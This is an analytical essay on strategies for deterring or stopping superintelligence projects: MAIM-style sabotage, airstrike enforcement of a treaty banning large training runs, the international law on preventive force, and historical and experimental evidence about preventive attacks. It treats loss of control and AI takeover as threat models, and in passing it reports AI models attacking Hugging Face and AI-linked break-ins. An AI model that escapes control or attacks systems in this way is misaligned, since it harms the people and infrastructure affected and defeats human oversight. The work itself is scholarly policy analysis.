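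MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state strikes before anyone has attacked, instead of striking back after an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He thinks peace held because neither side could escape retaliation for a first strike, and that MAIM would make first strikes routine. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call this preemption, though most of it would normally count as prevention.

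### The main objections

A threat deters only if the other side believes it and would rather stop than suffer the consequences. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that a threat to attack AI projects would meet either condition. Writing for RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American military, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also thought that a state would lose about as much by halting a project as by having it destroyed in an attack, so it might as well carry on.

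In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, add that the victim can also make threats. They note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

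Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a government determined to race. It would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer methods if its rivals had tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it raced anyway, its rivals would at least know its intentions, and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps." This is a reasonable defense of the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. But the proposal was attractive because nobody would have to carry out the threat, and these next steps presumably include war.

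*Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helps explain why sabotage might lead to escalation. It uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes it not worth taking even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. But a government that hopes for world domination won't give up because of a delay, so its rivals would also have to threaten punishment, which strategists generally consider more likely to escalate.

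Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research is automated gradually, and a government could advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Abecassis thinks that waiting to attack until AI begins recursively improving itself leaves almost no margin for error. He adds that developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that they often extend its abilities after training.

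Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold.

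The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a government knows whether it has shut down someone's power grid but may not know whether its own companies have begun a recursion. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic was already alarmed that AI had started to speed up AI development. If that was an early stage of a recursion, it drew no public threat of sabotage.

The central objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that even a clear red line is of little use if nobody can detect a rival crossing it. Abecassis argues that the proposal is circular because threats are meant to force rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia."

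Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They think a deterrence regime would at least give governments a reason to develop verification methods, such as checks on where chips are. That is fair, but a government with a policy of attacking on suspicion is more likely to attack because of a mistaken report.

Spies would also learn more about the risk of domination than about the risk of an accidental loss of control. They might find out how many chips a project has and how well its model performs on tests. But the project's own developers may not know whether people will keep control of the model, so spies may not be able to learn this from them.

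The remaining objection is that sabotage may not stop a project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Abecassis notes that developers can restore a saved copy of their model, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and AI progress slowed on both sides but continued.

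Hendrycks and Khoja answer this point better by noting that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile, and protecting all of it would take time that a state racing to build AI can't spare. This suggests that sabotage could cause a serious delay, though probably not a permanent halt.

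The value of a delay depends on which danger a government fears. If it fears domination by a rival, it can use the time to catch up, and it may not need to destroy anything. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted stealing a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. If the government fears an accident, a delay helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer. Stealing the model would make an accident more likely, because two countries would then have a system that they may be unable to control.

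### How likely states are to behave this way

Wildeford and Delaney complained that MAIM's authors never made clear whether they were predicting what states will do or recommending it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two questions. His version of the prediction has three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China comes to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70 percent likely).
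2. If so, it attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Delaney doesn't mention that the same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to a continued race under attack or a major war. His estimates are rough guesses, as he would presumably agree, but the 17 percent risk makes the 25 percent figure less encouraging.

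Loss of control is a small part of the prediction, where Delaney lists it as one of several reasons China might expect to lose everything. It matters much more to whether MAIM is desirable. Delaney thinks that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without extra time, and how much value a future shared with China would have. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause could support even missile strikes to get one.

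Delaney suggests several policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, including raising China's concern about the risks of racing to superintelligence. This would support MAIM because a more frightened China would make more credible threats.

As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the promise be backed by better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and a society better able to withstand AI-related harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favors resilience over winning the AI race or slowing it down.

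Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single step would give one country absolute power. If he is right, countries have much less reason to fear sudden domination. His plan also suits accidents on the scale of the break-ins of summer 2026, which companies could recover from. It offers less protection against an accident that would kill everyone, since no society can be resilient to extinction.

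### Bombing to enforce a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, bases his argument on loss of control alone. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He argued that superintelligence "can have no true owner" and would kill Americans and Chinese alike. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement started assembling the necessary computers, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

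Some readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He also said that countries should announce well in advance what would make them use force, because he thought uncertainty on this point had started both world wars. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan.

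Yudkowsky told governments not to frame anything as a conflict between national interests. Under his plan, the United States would shut down its own projects too, so nobody could accuse it of bombing a competitor to get ahead. But he also ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Treating AI as a threat to all of humanity allows that ranking if the danger is certain enough.

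By 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were putting more emphasis on persuasion. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to break the ban, because there is nothing to win. They give the example of North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of the world but hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die. If a country pressed ahead anyway, they write, the signatories might need to use military force. They call this "not ideal" and want governments to make the threat so clear that they never have to carry it out.

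Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might take the risk if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think extinction is far more likely than that. But many experts put the chance at around 10 percent, much closer to the reckless government's estimate than to theirs. So even leaders who accept the usual expert warnings might refuse to sign, and the coalition might have to use force more often than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

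MIRI has since drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate and monitor advanced chips and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. It would also ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues say the halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover," although they hope people with other worries will support it.

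They explain why two countries aren't enough. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans. Their list of enforcement measures ends with "disrupt ASI [artificial superintelligence] development if needed."

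Their limit solves one of MAIM's worst problems, because a number of operations is much easier to define than a recursion. In his essay on MAIM, Abecassis asked for red lines at this earlier stage, such as the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. But a project can cross such an early line long before it becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the computation the treaty would allow, and it didn't endanger anyone's survival. Scher and colleagues have good reason to be this cautious, because nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous. Even so, a country could face disruption for training a model that was almost certainly harmless.

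### A rule that one state never accepted

Yudkowsky objects to claims that he advocates violence. He argues that all law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force is importantly different from a private attack. In the case of AI, basing force on an agreed rule has advantages. The rule is public, so governments know in advance what will provoke an attack. It also binds the countries that enforce it, and any state that signed the treaty has accepted it.

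These advantages all apply when a signatory cheats, but a state that never signed has agreed to nothing and could reasonably see the coalition as foreign powers that have appointed themselves police. Yudkowsky admits that most treaties bind only their members and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary.

Experience with nuclear weapons gives little support to the case for enforcing limits on AI by military attack. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs without suffering an attack that stopped them. Iraq and Iran did join, and other countries bombed their nuclear sites. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for the kind of enforcement they want. But the treaty doesn't authorize its members to bomb anyone, and the United States decided on its own to strike.

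The distinction between joint enforcement and a lone attack partly holds. A country outside the agreement would know where the line was, and it could see that the enforcing countries had given up the technology too. That answers the suspicion that they only want to keep it for themselves. But it doesn't give them authority over a country that refused to join. They would have to justify bombing that country by citing the danger, as a lone attacker would.

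The distinction is also weak in the case of the treaty's two strongest members, the United States and China, which would be the only initial members of its executive council. If China cheated, the United States would have no higher authority to appeal to and would be back to threatening sabotage, as under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja would see this as support for their argument that deterrence has to come first, because wary rivals won't agree to a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

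### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. This is a problem for any strategy that relies on public threats to bomb data centers.

The main exception to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many governments and lawyers think it also covers an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." In 2002 the Bush administration argued for a looser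 standard of imminence to deal with terrorists and hostile states that seek weapons of mass destruction, but few other governments agreed.

Fear of domination doesn't meet even the looser test very well. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war," and that a rival who sabotages the attempt is defending itself. Present law doesn't support them. A state that becomes very powerful hasn't yet attacked anyone, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limit.

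Loss of control fits self-defense even less well, because nobody is planning an attack. The plea of necessity fits better, since it can excuse a state for breaking an obligation to escape a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, and the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. The danger came from a foreign ship's accident rather than from an enemy, and no government protested.

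A plea of necessity requires an imminent peril, but in a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky would say that superintelligence meets this standard, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could not say so.

The other conditions are hard to satisfy. The act must be the only way to avoid the peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to create the situation, which would weaken the plea of a government with its own superintelligence project. Most importantly, necessity can't excuse aggression, so most lawyers think it can't justify bombing another country. Bombing a data center in China would differ from bombing the *Torrey Canyon*, which was an abandoned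 ship in international waters.

Covert sabotage is harder to classify. The International Court of Justice has reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, so a small act of sabotage may be illegal without giving the victim a right to respond with force. The United States instead holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. Experts who studied the law of cyberwarfare for a NATO-backed center in Estonia generally considered Stuxnet a use of force, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. A government that chose sabotage because it seemed to fall short of an armed attack couldn't rely on its victim to agree.

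International law allows a state to respond to another's illegal act with measures that would otherwise be illegal, provided they don't involve force. No treaty now forbids building a superintelligence, so there is usually no illegal act to respond to. MIRI's proposed treaty would make building one illegal for its members, and some cyber operations against a member that cheated might then be lawful. A treaty can't bind a state without its consent, so this one wouldn't make such operations lawful against non-members.

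The UN Security Council can declare almost anything a threat to peace and authorize force against it, whether or not the target country has signed a treaty. If the United States and China agreed, and no other permanent member used its veto, they could lawfully stop a superintelligence project in most countries. But each permanent member can veto action against itself, so the Council could not authorize force against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence. Bernard Baruch saw the same problem in 1946, when he asked the great powers to give up their vetoes over punishments for violating atomic energy controls.

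### Researchers' proposals and government policy

People with good connections have proposed these strategies, but that does not make them government policy. Mazarr judges that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. President Trump has dismissed the danger as a hoax, so his administration is also unlikely to have adopted a policy based on it.

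RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers three scenarios for preventive military action and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. But that probability depends heavily on what people believe about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sums up the study's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI." Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also holds that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more to stability than its actual capabilities.

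MAIM's defenders expect those beliefs to change. Wildeford and Delaney point out that most people now consider training an AI model normal and firing missiles at a data center outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They want governments to become more vigilant about superintelligence and more accepting of efforts to disrupt it. They write that states will then have little difficulty justifying such attacks at home and abroad. In the terms of securitization theory, they are relying on a future audience to accept the attacks as justified.

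Actions on the lower rungs of the ladder require persuading far fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have a mandate to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. An American or Chinese leader could therefore order covert sabotage of an AI project without announcing a doctrine or first persuading the public that AI threatens anyone's survival.

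## What past cases and experiments show about threat claims and force

Governments have attacked dangerous foreign projects mainly when the owner was already an enemy and couldn't retaliate strongly. It is much less clear that calling a project a threat to survival makes an attack more likely. Leaders have made that claim and then held back, and have attacked while saying nothing in public. Experiments give somewhat better evidence that people who feel threatened will support a strike, but very little of the evidence is about AI.

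### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In the autumn of 2001, American officials learned that retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance that such people were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This rule, known as the one-percent doctrine, leaves out both how likely the danger is and how much harm the response may do.

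The Bush administration made a similar idea public policy in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union but might fail against terrorists and the states that helped them. "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction," it said, so the United States might have to act even if it didn't know when or where an enemy would strike.

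The campaign for war with Iraq began at about the same time. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was no doubt Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and then Bush warned that the final proof might be a mushroom cloud. This was threat framing because it presented an enemy who had to be stopped soon. But officials mostly talked about losing a city rather than the whole country, so Iraq is only an approximate test of the effect of claims about national survival.

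Congress authorized the war that October, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, and the British Parliament agreed in March 2003. The UN Security Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a last chance to disarm, but France, Russia and others wouldn't support a second resolution authorizing an invasion. A vote in Turkey's parliament to let American troops cross the country fell just short of the majority it needed, so the invaders lost their northern front. All these bodies had heard much the same claims, and those that refused could make the war harder but couldn't prevent it, because the agreement of the others was enough to start it.

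The campaign's effect on the American public is hard to see in the polls. In February 2001, about 52 percent of Americans told Gallup they favored sending ground troops to remove Saddam. Support rose to 74 percent that November, soon after the September 11 attacks, and fell back to 53 percent by August 2002. It then stayed between roughly 50 and 65 percent for most of the campaign. The attacks seem to have moved opinion more than anything officials later said about Iraq, although support might have kept falling without the campaign.

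The administration may also have decided on war before it decided how to justify it. A 1998 law had already made Saddam's removal American policy. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington with the impression that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, later said officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was "the one issue that everyone could agree on." If he was right, the weapons claim gave officials who already wanted war for different reasons a case they could make together.

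The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The failure to find the weapons also made later warnings harder to believe. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British House of Commons refused to support strikes on Syria. Syria did have chemical weapons, but many members mentioned Iraq.

### Two Israeli strikes

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 without first arguing publicly that the reactor threatened its survival. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet had secretly approved the attack months earlier, despite objections from the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad. In a statement after the attack, quoted in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Begin said that if Israel had waited, Saddam would have built several bombs and "this country and this people would have been lost."

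There is little reason to doubt that Begin meant it. But only a small circle had to accept the claim for the attack to happen, and few foreign governments accepted it. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under international safeguards. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. The Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favor, but Israel suffered no lasting punishment.

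Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed it but may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort had been unfocused before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a much larger secret program. The 1991 Gulf War cut that program short. Bombing an AI laboratory could also lead its researchers to continue their work in secret.

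In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because striking a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback." Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September and didn't officially admit it for more than ten years. According to Fuhrmann, few leaders condemned the strike, and some observers concluded that other governments were secretly pleased.

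Israel drew less criticism for bombing a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, when it said nothing publicly, than for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Prime Minister Begin appealed to national survival. Syria's silence also limited the criticism in 2007, since it bulldozed the site instead of showing it to the world.

### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

American officials described the Soviet Union in far more alarming terms than Bush used about Iraq. In NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, they wrote that the conflict involved "the fulfillment or destruction not only of this Republic but of civilization itself." The Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb eight months earlier. The officials also considered attacking first but rejected it because they doubted that the American arsenal could force the Soviets to surrender and thought many Americans would find a surprise attack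 repugnant.

Some US officials argued publicly for preventive war. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration quickly disowned the speech. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. President Eisenhower's government formally ruled out preventive war in 1954.

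The United States came closer to attacking China. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and Fuhrmann reports that Kennedy's advisers considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's facilities or sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China held its first test a month later.

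Part of the reason was that a State Department analyst had studied what a small nuclear arsenal would let Beijing do and concluded that it would not change much. This was desecuritization on a small scale, in which officials looked harder at the danger, found it less serious than the president had feared, and returned to ordinary deterrence. They turned out to be broadly right. The Soviet Union also considered striking Chinese nuclear sites, during a border conflict in 1969, but held back.

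In these cases, strong language was a poor predictor of attack. American officials thought civilization was at stake in 1950 and didn't attack, while Israel said nothing publicly before it bombed Syria. Iraq and Syria could do little harm to their attackers, whereas a war with the Soviet Union or China would have been huge. But these are a few famous cases, and historians remember them partly because a state attacked or nearly did.

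### A larger set of nuclear cases

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which one country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and used statistics to find out what made this more likely. They argued that governments consider attacking when a particular country's bomb looks especially threatening. They expected it to look more threatening if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the country developing the bomb had a highly authoritarian government, and if their foreign policies clashed.

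The results supported them. In their statistical model, past violent conflict had a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with plausible values from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same figures. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show that the data include the right cases.

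Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation deters attackers. Some of the cases Fuhrmann describes are hard to reconcile with that finding. He writes that the likely military consequences helped stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea. India's leaders approved an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off partly because they expected international condemnation.

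How cases were counted may explain the disagreement. If cancelled strikes count the same as completed ones, the drawbacks that led governments to cancel barely show up in the results. The finding is therefore better evidence about which countries consider attacking than about which ones attack.

Most of the attacks in this period also took place during wars or in their aftermath. The Allies bombed a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak was the only attack between 1941 and 2000 that came without recent fighting between the two sides. Researchers can learn little from statistics about an event that happened once in sixty years.

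A more important limit here is that Fuhrmann and Kreps measured circumstances that make a country look threatening, such as an old war or a dictator, but not what anyone said about the country. Those circumstances look threatening with or without speeches, so the study supports the idea that fear leads governments to consider force, but it can't show whether a securitizing move adds to the fear.

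### Experiments on public support

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) surveyed about 1,270 Americans and 760 Britons about a hypothetical country that was developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether they described the country as a democracy, then asked whether people would support a strike on its nuclear sites. Support was about 11 percentage points higher in the United States, and 13 points higher in Britain, when the country wasn't a democracy.

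Tomz and Weeks then looked at why people were more willing to attack an undemocratic country than a democracy. People thought an undemocratic country was more threatening and felt that attacking it was less immoral. Their expectations about the strike's cost and chances of success explained little of the difference.

So a single phrase can noticeably change support for preventive force. But the phrase described the country's government, and participants inferred the threat themselves. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign how threatened people felt, something else might explain part of the effect. Some scholars suspect race, because Americans told that a country isn't democratic may also picture its people as less white, but others dispute this. Participants also didn't hear an opponent argue against the strike, which they would in a real debate.

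The effect may not hold in China. In similar experiments in Brazil and China, approval by the United Nations changed people's support for force more than the target's form of government did. Once researchers accounted for UN approval, Chinese respondents didn't seem to distinguish between democracies and other countries.

People do consider whether an attack will work when they are told the odds. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans whether they would prefer nuclear or conventional missiles for destroying a hypothetical al-Qaeda bomb laboratory in Syria. When both were equally likely to succeed, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear ones. When the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed, about 51 percent did, despite the strong taboo against using nuclear weapons. No one can reliably estimate such odds for an attack on an AI project.

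### Surveys and wargames about AI

Direct evidence about attacks on AI projects is scarce, but there is some evidence of how the people closest to such a decision see the danger. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank; 87 percent had worked for the government or still did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

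Most of them evidently had something short of extinction in mind, because a majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next fifty years below 1 percent. They also worried more about enemies misusing AI than about people gradually ceding agency to it. From a list of threats to the country, 72 percent ranked misuse among the top three, and 39 percent ranked ceding agency there.

The respondents favored fairly ordinary remedies. About three quarters rated testing models as effective against catastrophic risks, and 61 percent thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. But 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 percent expected AI to reduce that risk. The question covered escalation in general, so we can't tell from the answers what respondents would think of bombing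 a data center.

The survey is still useful because it shows that respondents took loss of control seriously and asked mainly for safeguards. They weren't a random sample, since nearly all had already worked on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the project. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and opinions may have hardened since.

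RAND ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with 50 participants in all (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). About a third were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, but in the second half the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

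The players' answers depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw that they couldn't do both. Players who didn't know whether more attacks were coming also leaned toward more aggressive responses.

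This exercise is the best evidence so far that loss of control can lead officials to cooperate with a rival rather than confront it. But the AI in the scenario had already spread everywhere, so players could not have stopped it by bombing a laboratory. They also didn't have to decide what to do about a Chinese company that had lost control of its own system. Players asked for a reliable way to trace AI agents to their owners, which suggests that officials in a real crisis would soon return to the question of who was to blame.

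*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, in which players heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within a year. Players who worried more about falling behind than about dangers to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

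Fear of AI itself appears to go with restraint, and fear of China's AI with confrontation. But the players already held these beliefs before the exercise, and someone who distrusts confrontation may worry more about safety for that reason. The exercise therefore can't show what would happen if a hawkish official came to believe the safety warnings. "Countering" China's progress can also mean many measures milder than an attack.

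The formal model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives more pessimistic results. The United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if neither did. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse. So does repeating the game, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. But the model leaves out officials' ability to misjudge or change their minds, and its results depend on assumptions about how governments value the outcomes, which may not hold.

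An experiment modeled on Tomz and Weeks's could help show whether warnings about losing control of AI make force more acceptable. Researchers could describe the same Chinese AI project to everyone, then tell some people, chosen at random, that it might give Beijing control of the world and the others that it might escape Beijing's control. They could then ask both groups whether they would support sabotage, air strikes or a treaty. The results would be more informative if officials took part as well as members of the public.

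### From enemies to accidents

When governments feared a foreign nuclear program, they mostly feared what its owner would do with the bomb. That is why attacks have been more common against authoritarian governments and past wartime enemies. As Fuhrmann remarks, nobody can imagine the United States bombing British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. By the same two factors, China is a natural target for the United States, since its government is authoritarian and the two fought in Korea. But neither factor helps much in judging the risk of an accident, because careless engineers are as dangerous in Britain as in China.

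Other differences point toward restraint. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas China has several hundred. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. Fuhrmann thought an attack on Iran was much less likely to succeed because Iran had about half a dozen important sites, and a large country's AI industry has far more. All of this evidence is about bombing, so little of it applies to covert sabotage, which leaves fewer records for scholars to count.

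The Iraq war suggests how an official might present a possible accident as an enemy's fault. The Bush administration argued both that Saddam would attack the United States himself and that he might give weapons to terrorists, which it said made his merely having them intolerable. An official could similarly describe China's carelessness with AI as a kind of aggression, and an audience that already distrusted China might not notice the difference.

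In the closest precedents, governments that feared an accident in another country responded peacefully. When the Soviet Union broke up, Americans worried that its successors would lose control of warheads and nuclear material, so Congress paid to help guard and dismantle them. The European Union required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining, and helped pay for the closures.

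Even the case that inspired the one-percent doctrine didn't lead to an attack on Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and was helping the United States in Afghanistan. The director of the CIA flew to Islamabad, and the Pakistani authorities detained and questioned the scientists. But the United States later invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons.

None of these dangers could have killed everyone, so no government had the strongest reason to use force. Russia accepted help securing its warheads partly because it badly needed the money, and both Russia and Pakistan also agreed that a stolen warhead would be a disaster. A government that thought the danger from its own AI was a hoax would not have that reason to accept help.

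## Whether warning about AI raises the risk of conflict

A warning that people may lose control of AI can make war more or less likely. Leaders who hear it may find a rival's project more frightening and conclude that AI will decide which country dominates. Officials who already wanted to attack that rival can also use the warning as a respectable justification. But leaders who take the warning seriously have less to gain from winning an AI race and good reason to slow down their own country's laboratories. They may also notice that the rival fears the same loss of control. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much of the warning leaders believe and whether they think it applies to their own side.

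### What would make a government attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND wrote the most direct study of whether the race for advanced AI could cause a preventive war. They released it in May 2025 as a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), and the final version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what the political consequences would be if companies or governments built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks.

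They explain the pressure to attack with four variables. The right-hand column of this table adds how a warning about loss of control might affect each one.

| Variable | Pressure to attack is higher if | Possible effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | The rival will gain a lot, quickly and for good | More pressure if leaders conclude that AI is decisive, less if they conclude that nobody could control it |
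| Effectiveness of an attack | A strike or sabotage would halt the rival's project | Little or none |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects little retaliation or blame | More pressure, because the attack can pass for a safety measure |
| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect war or extreme demands from the rival later | More pressure if the warning blames the rival, less if it points to a common interest |

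Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, the beliefs of American leaders deserve the most attention, because American companies are ahead.

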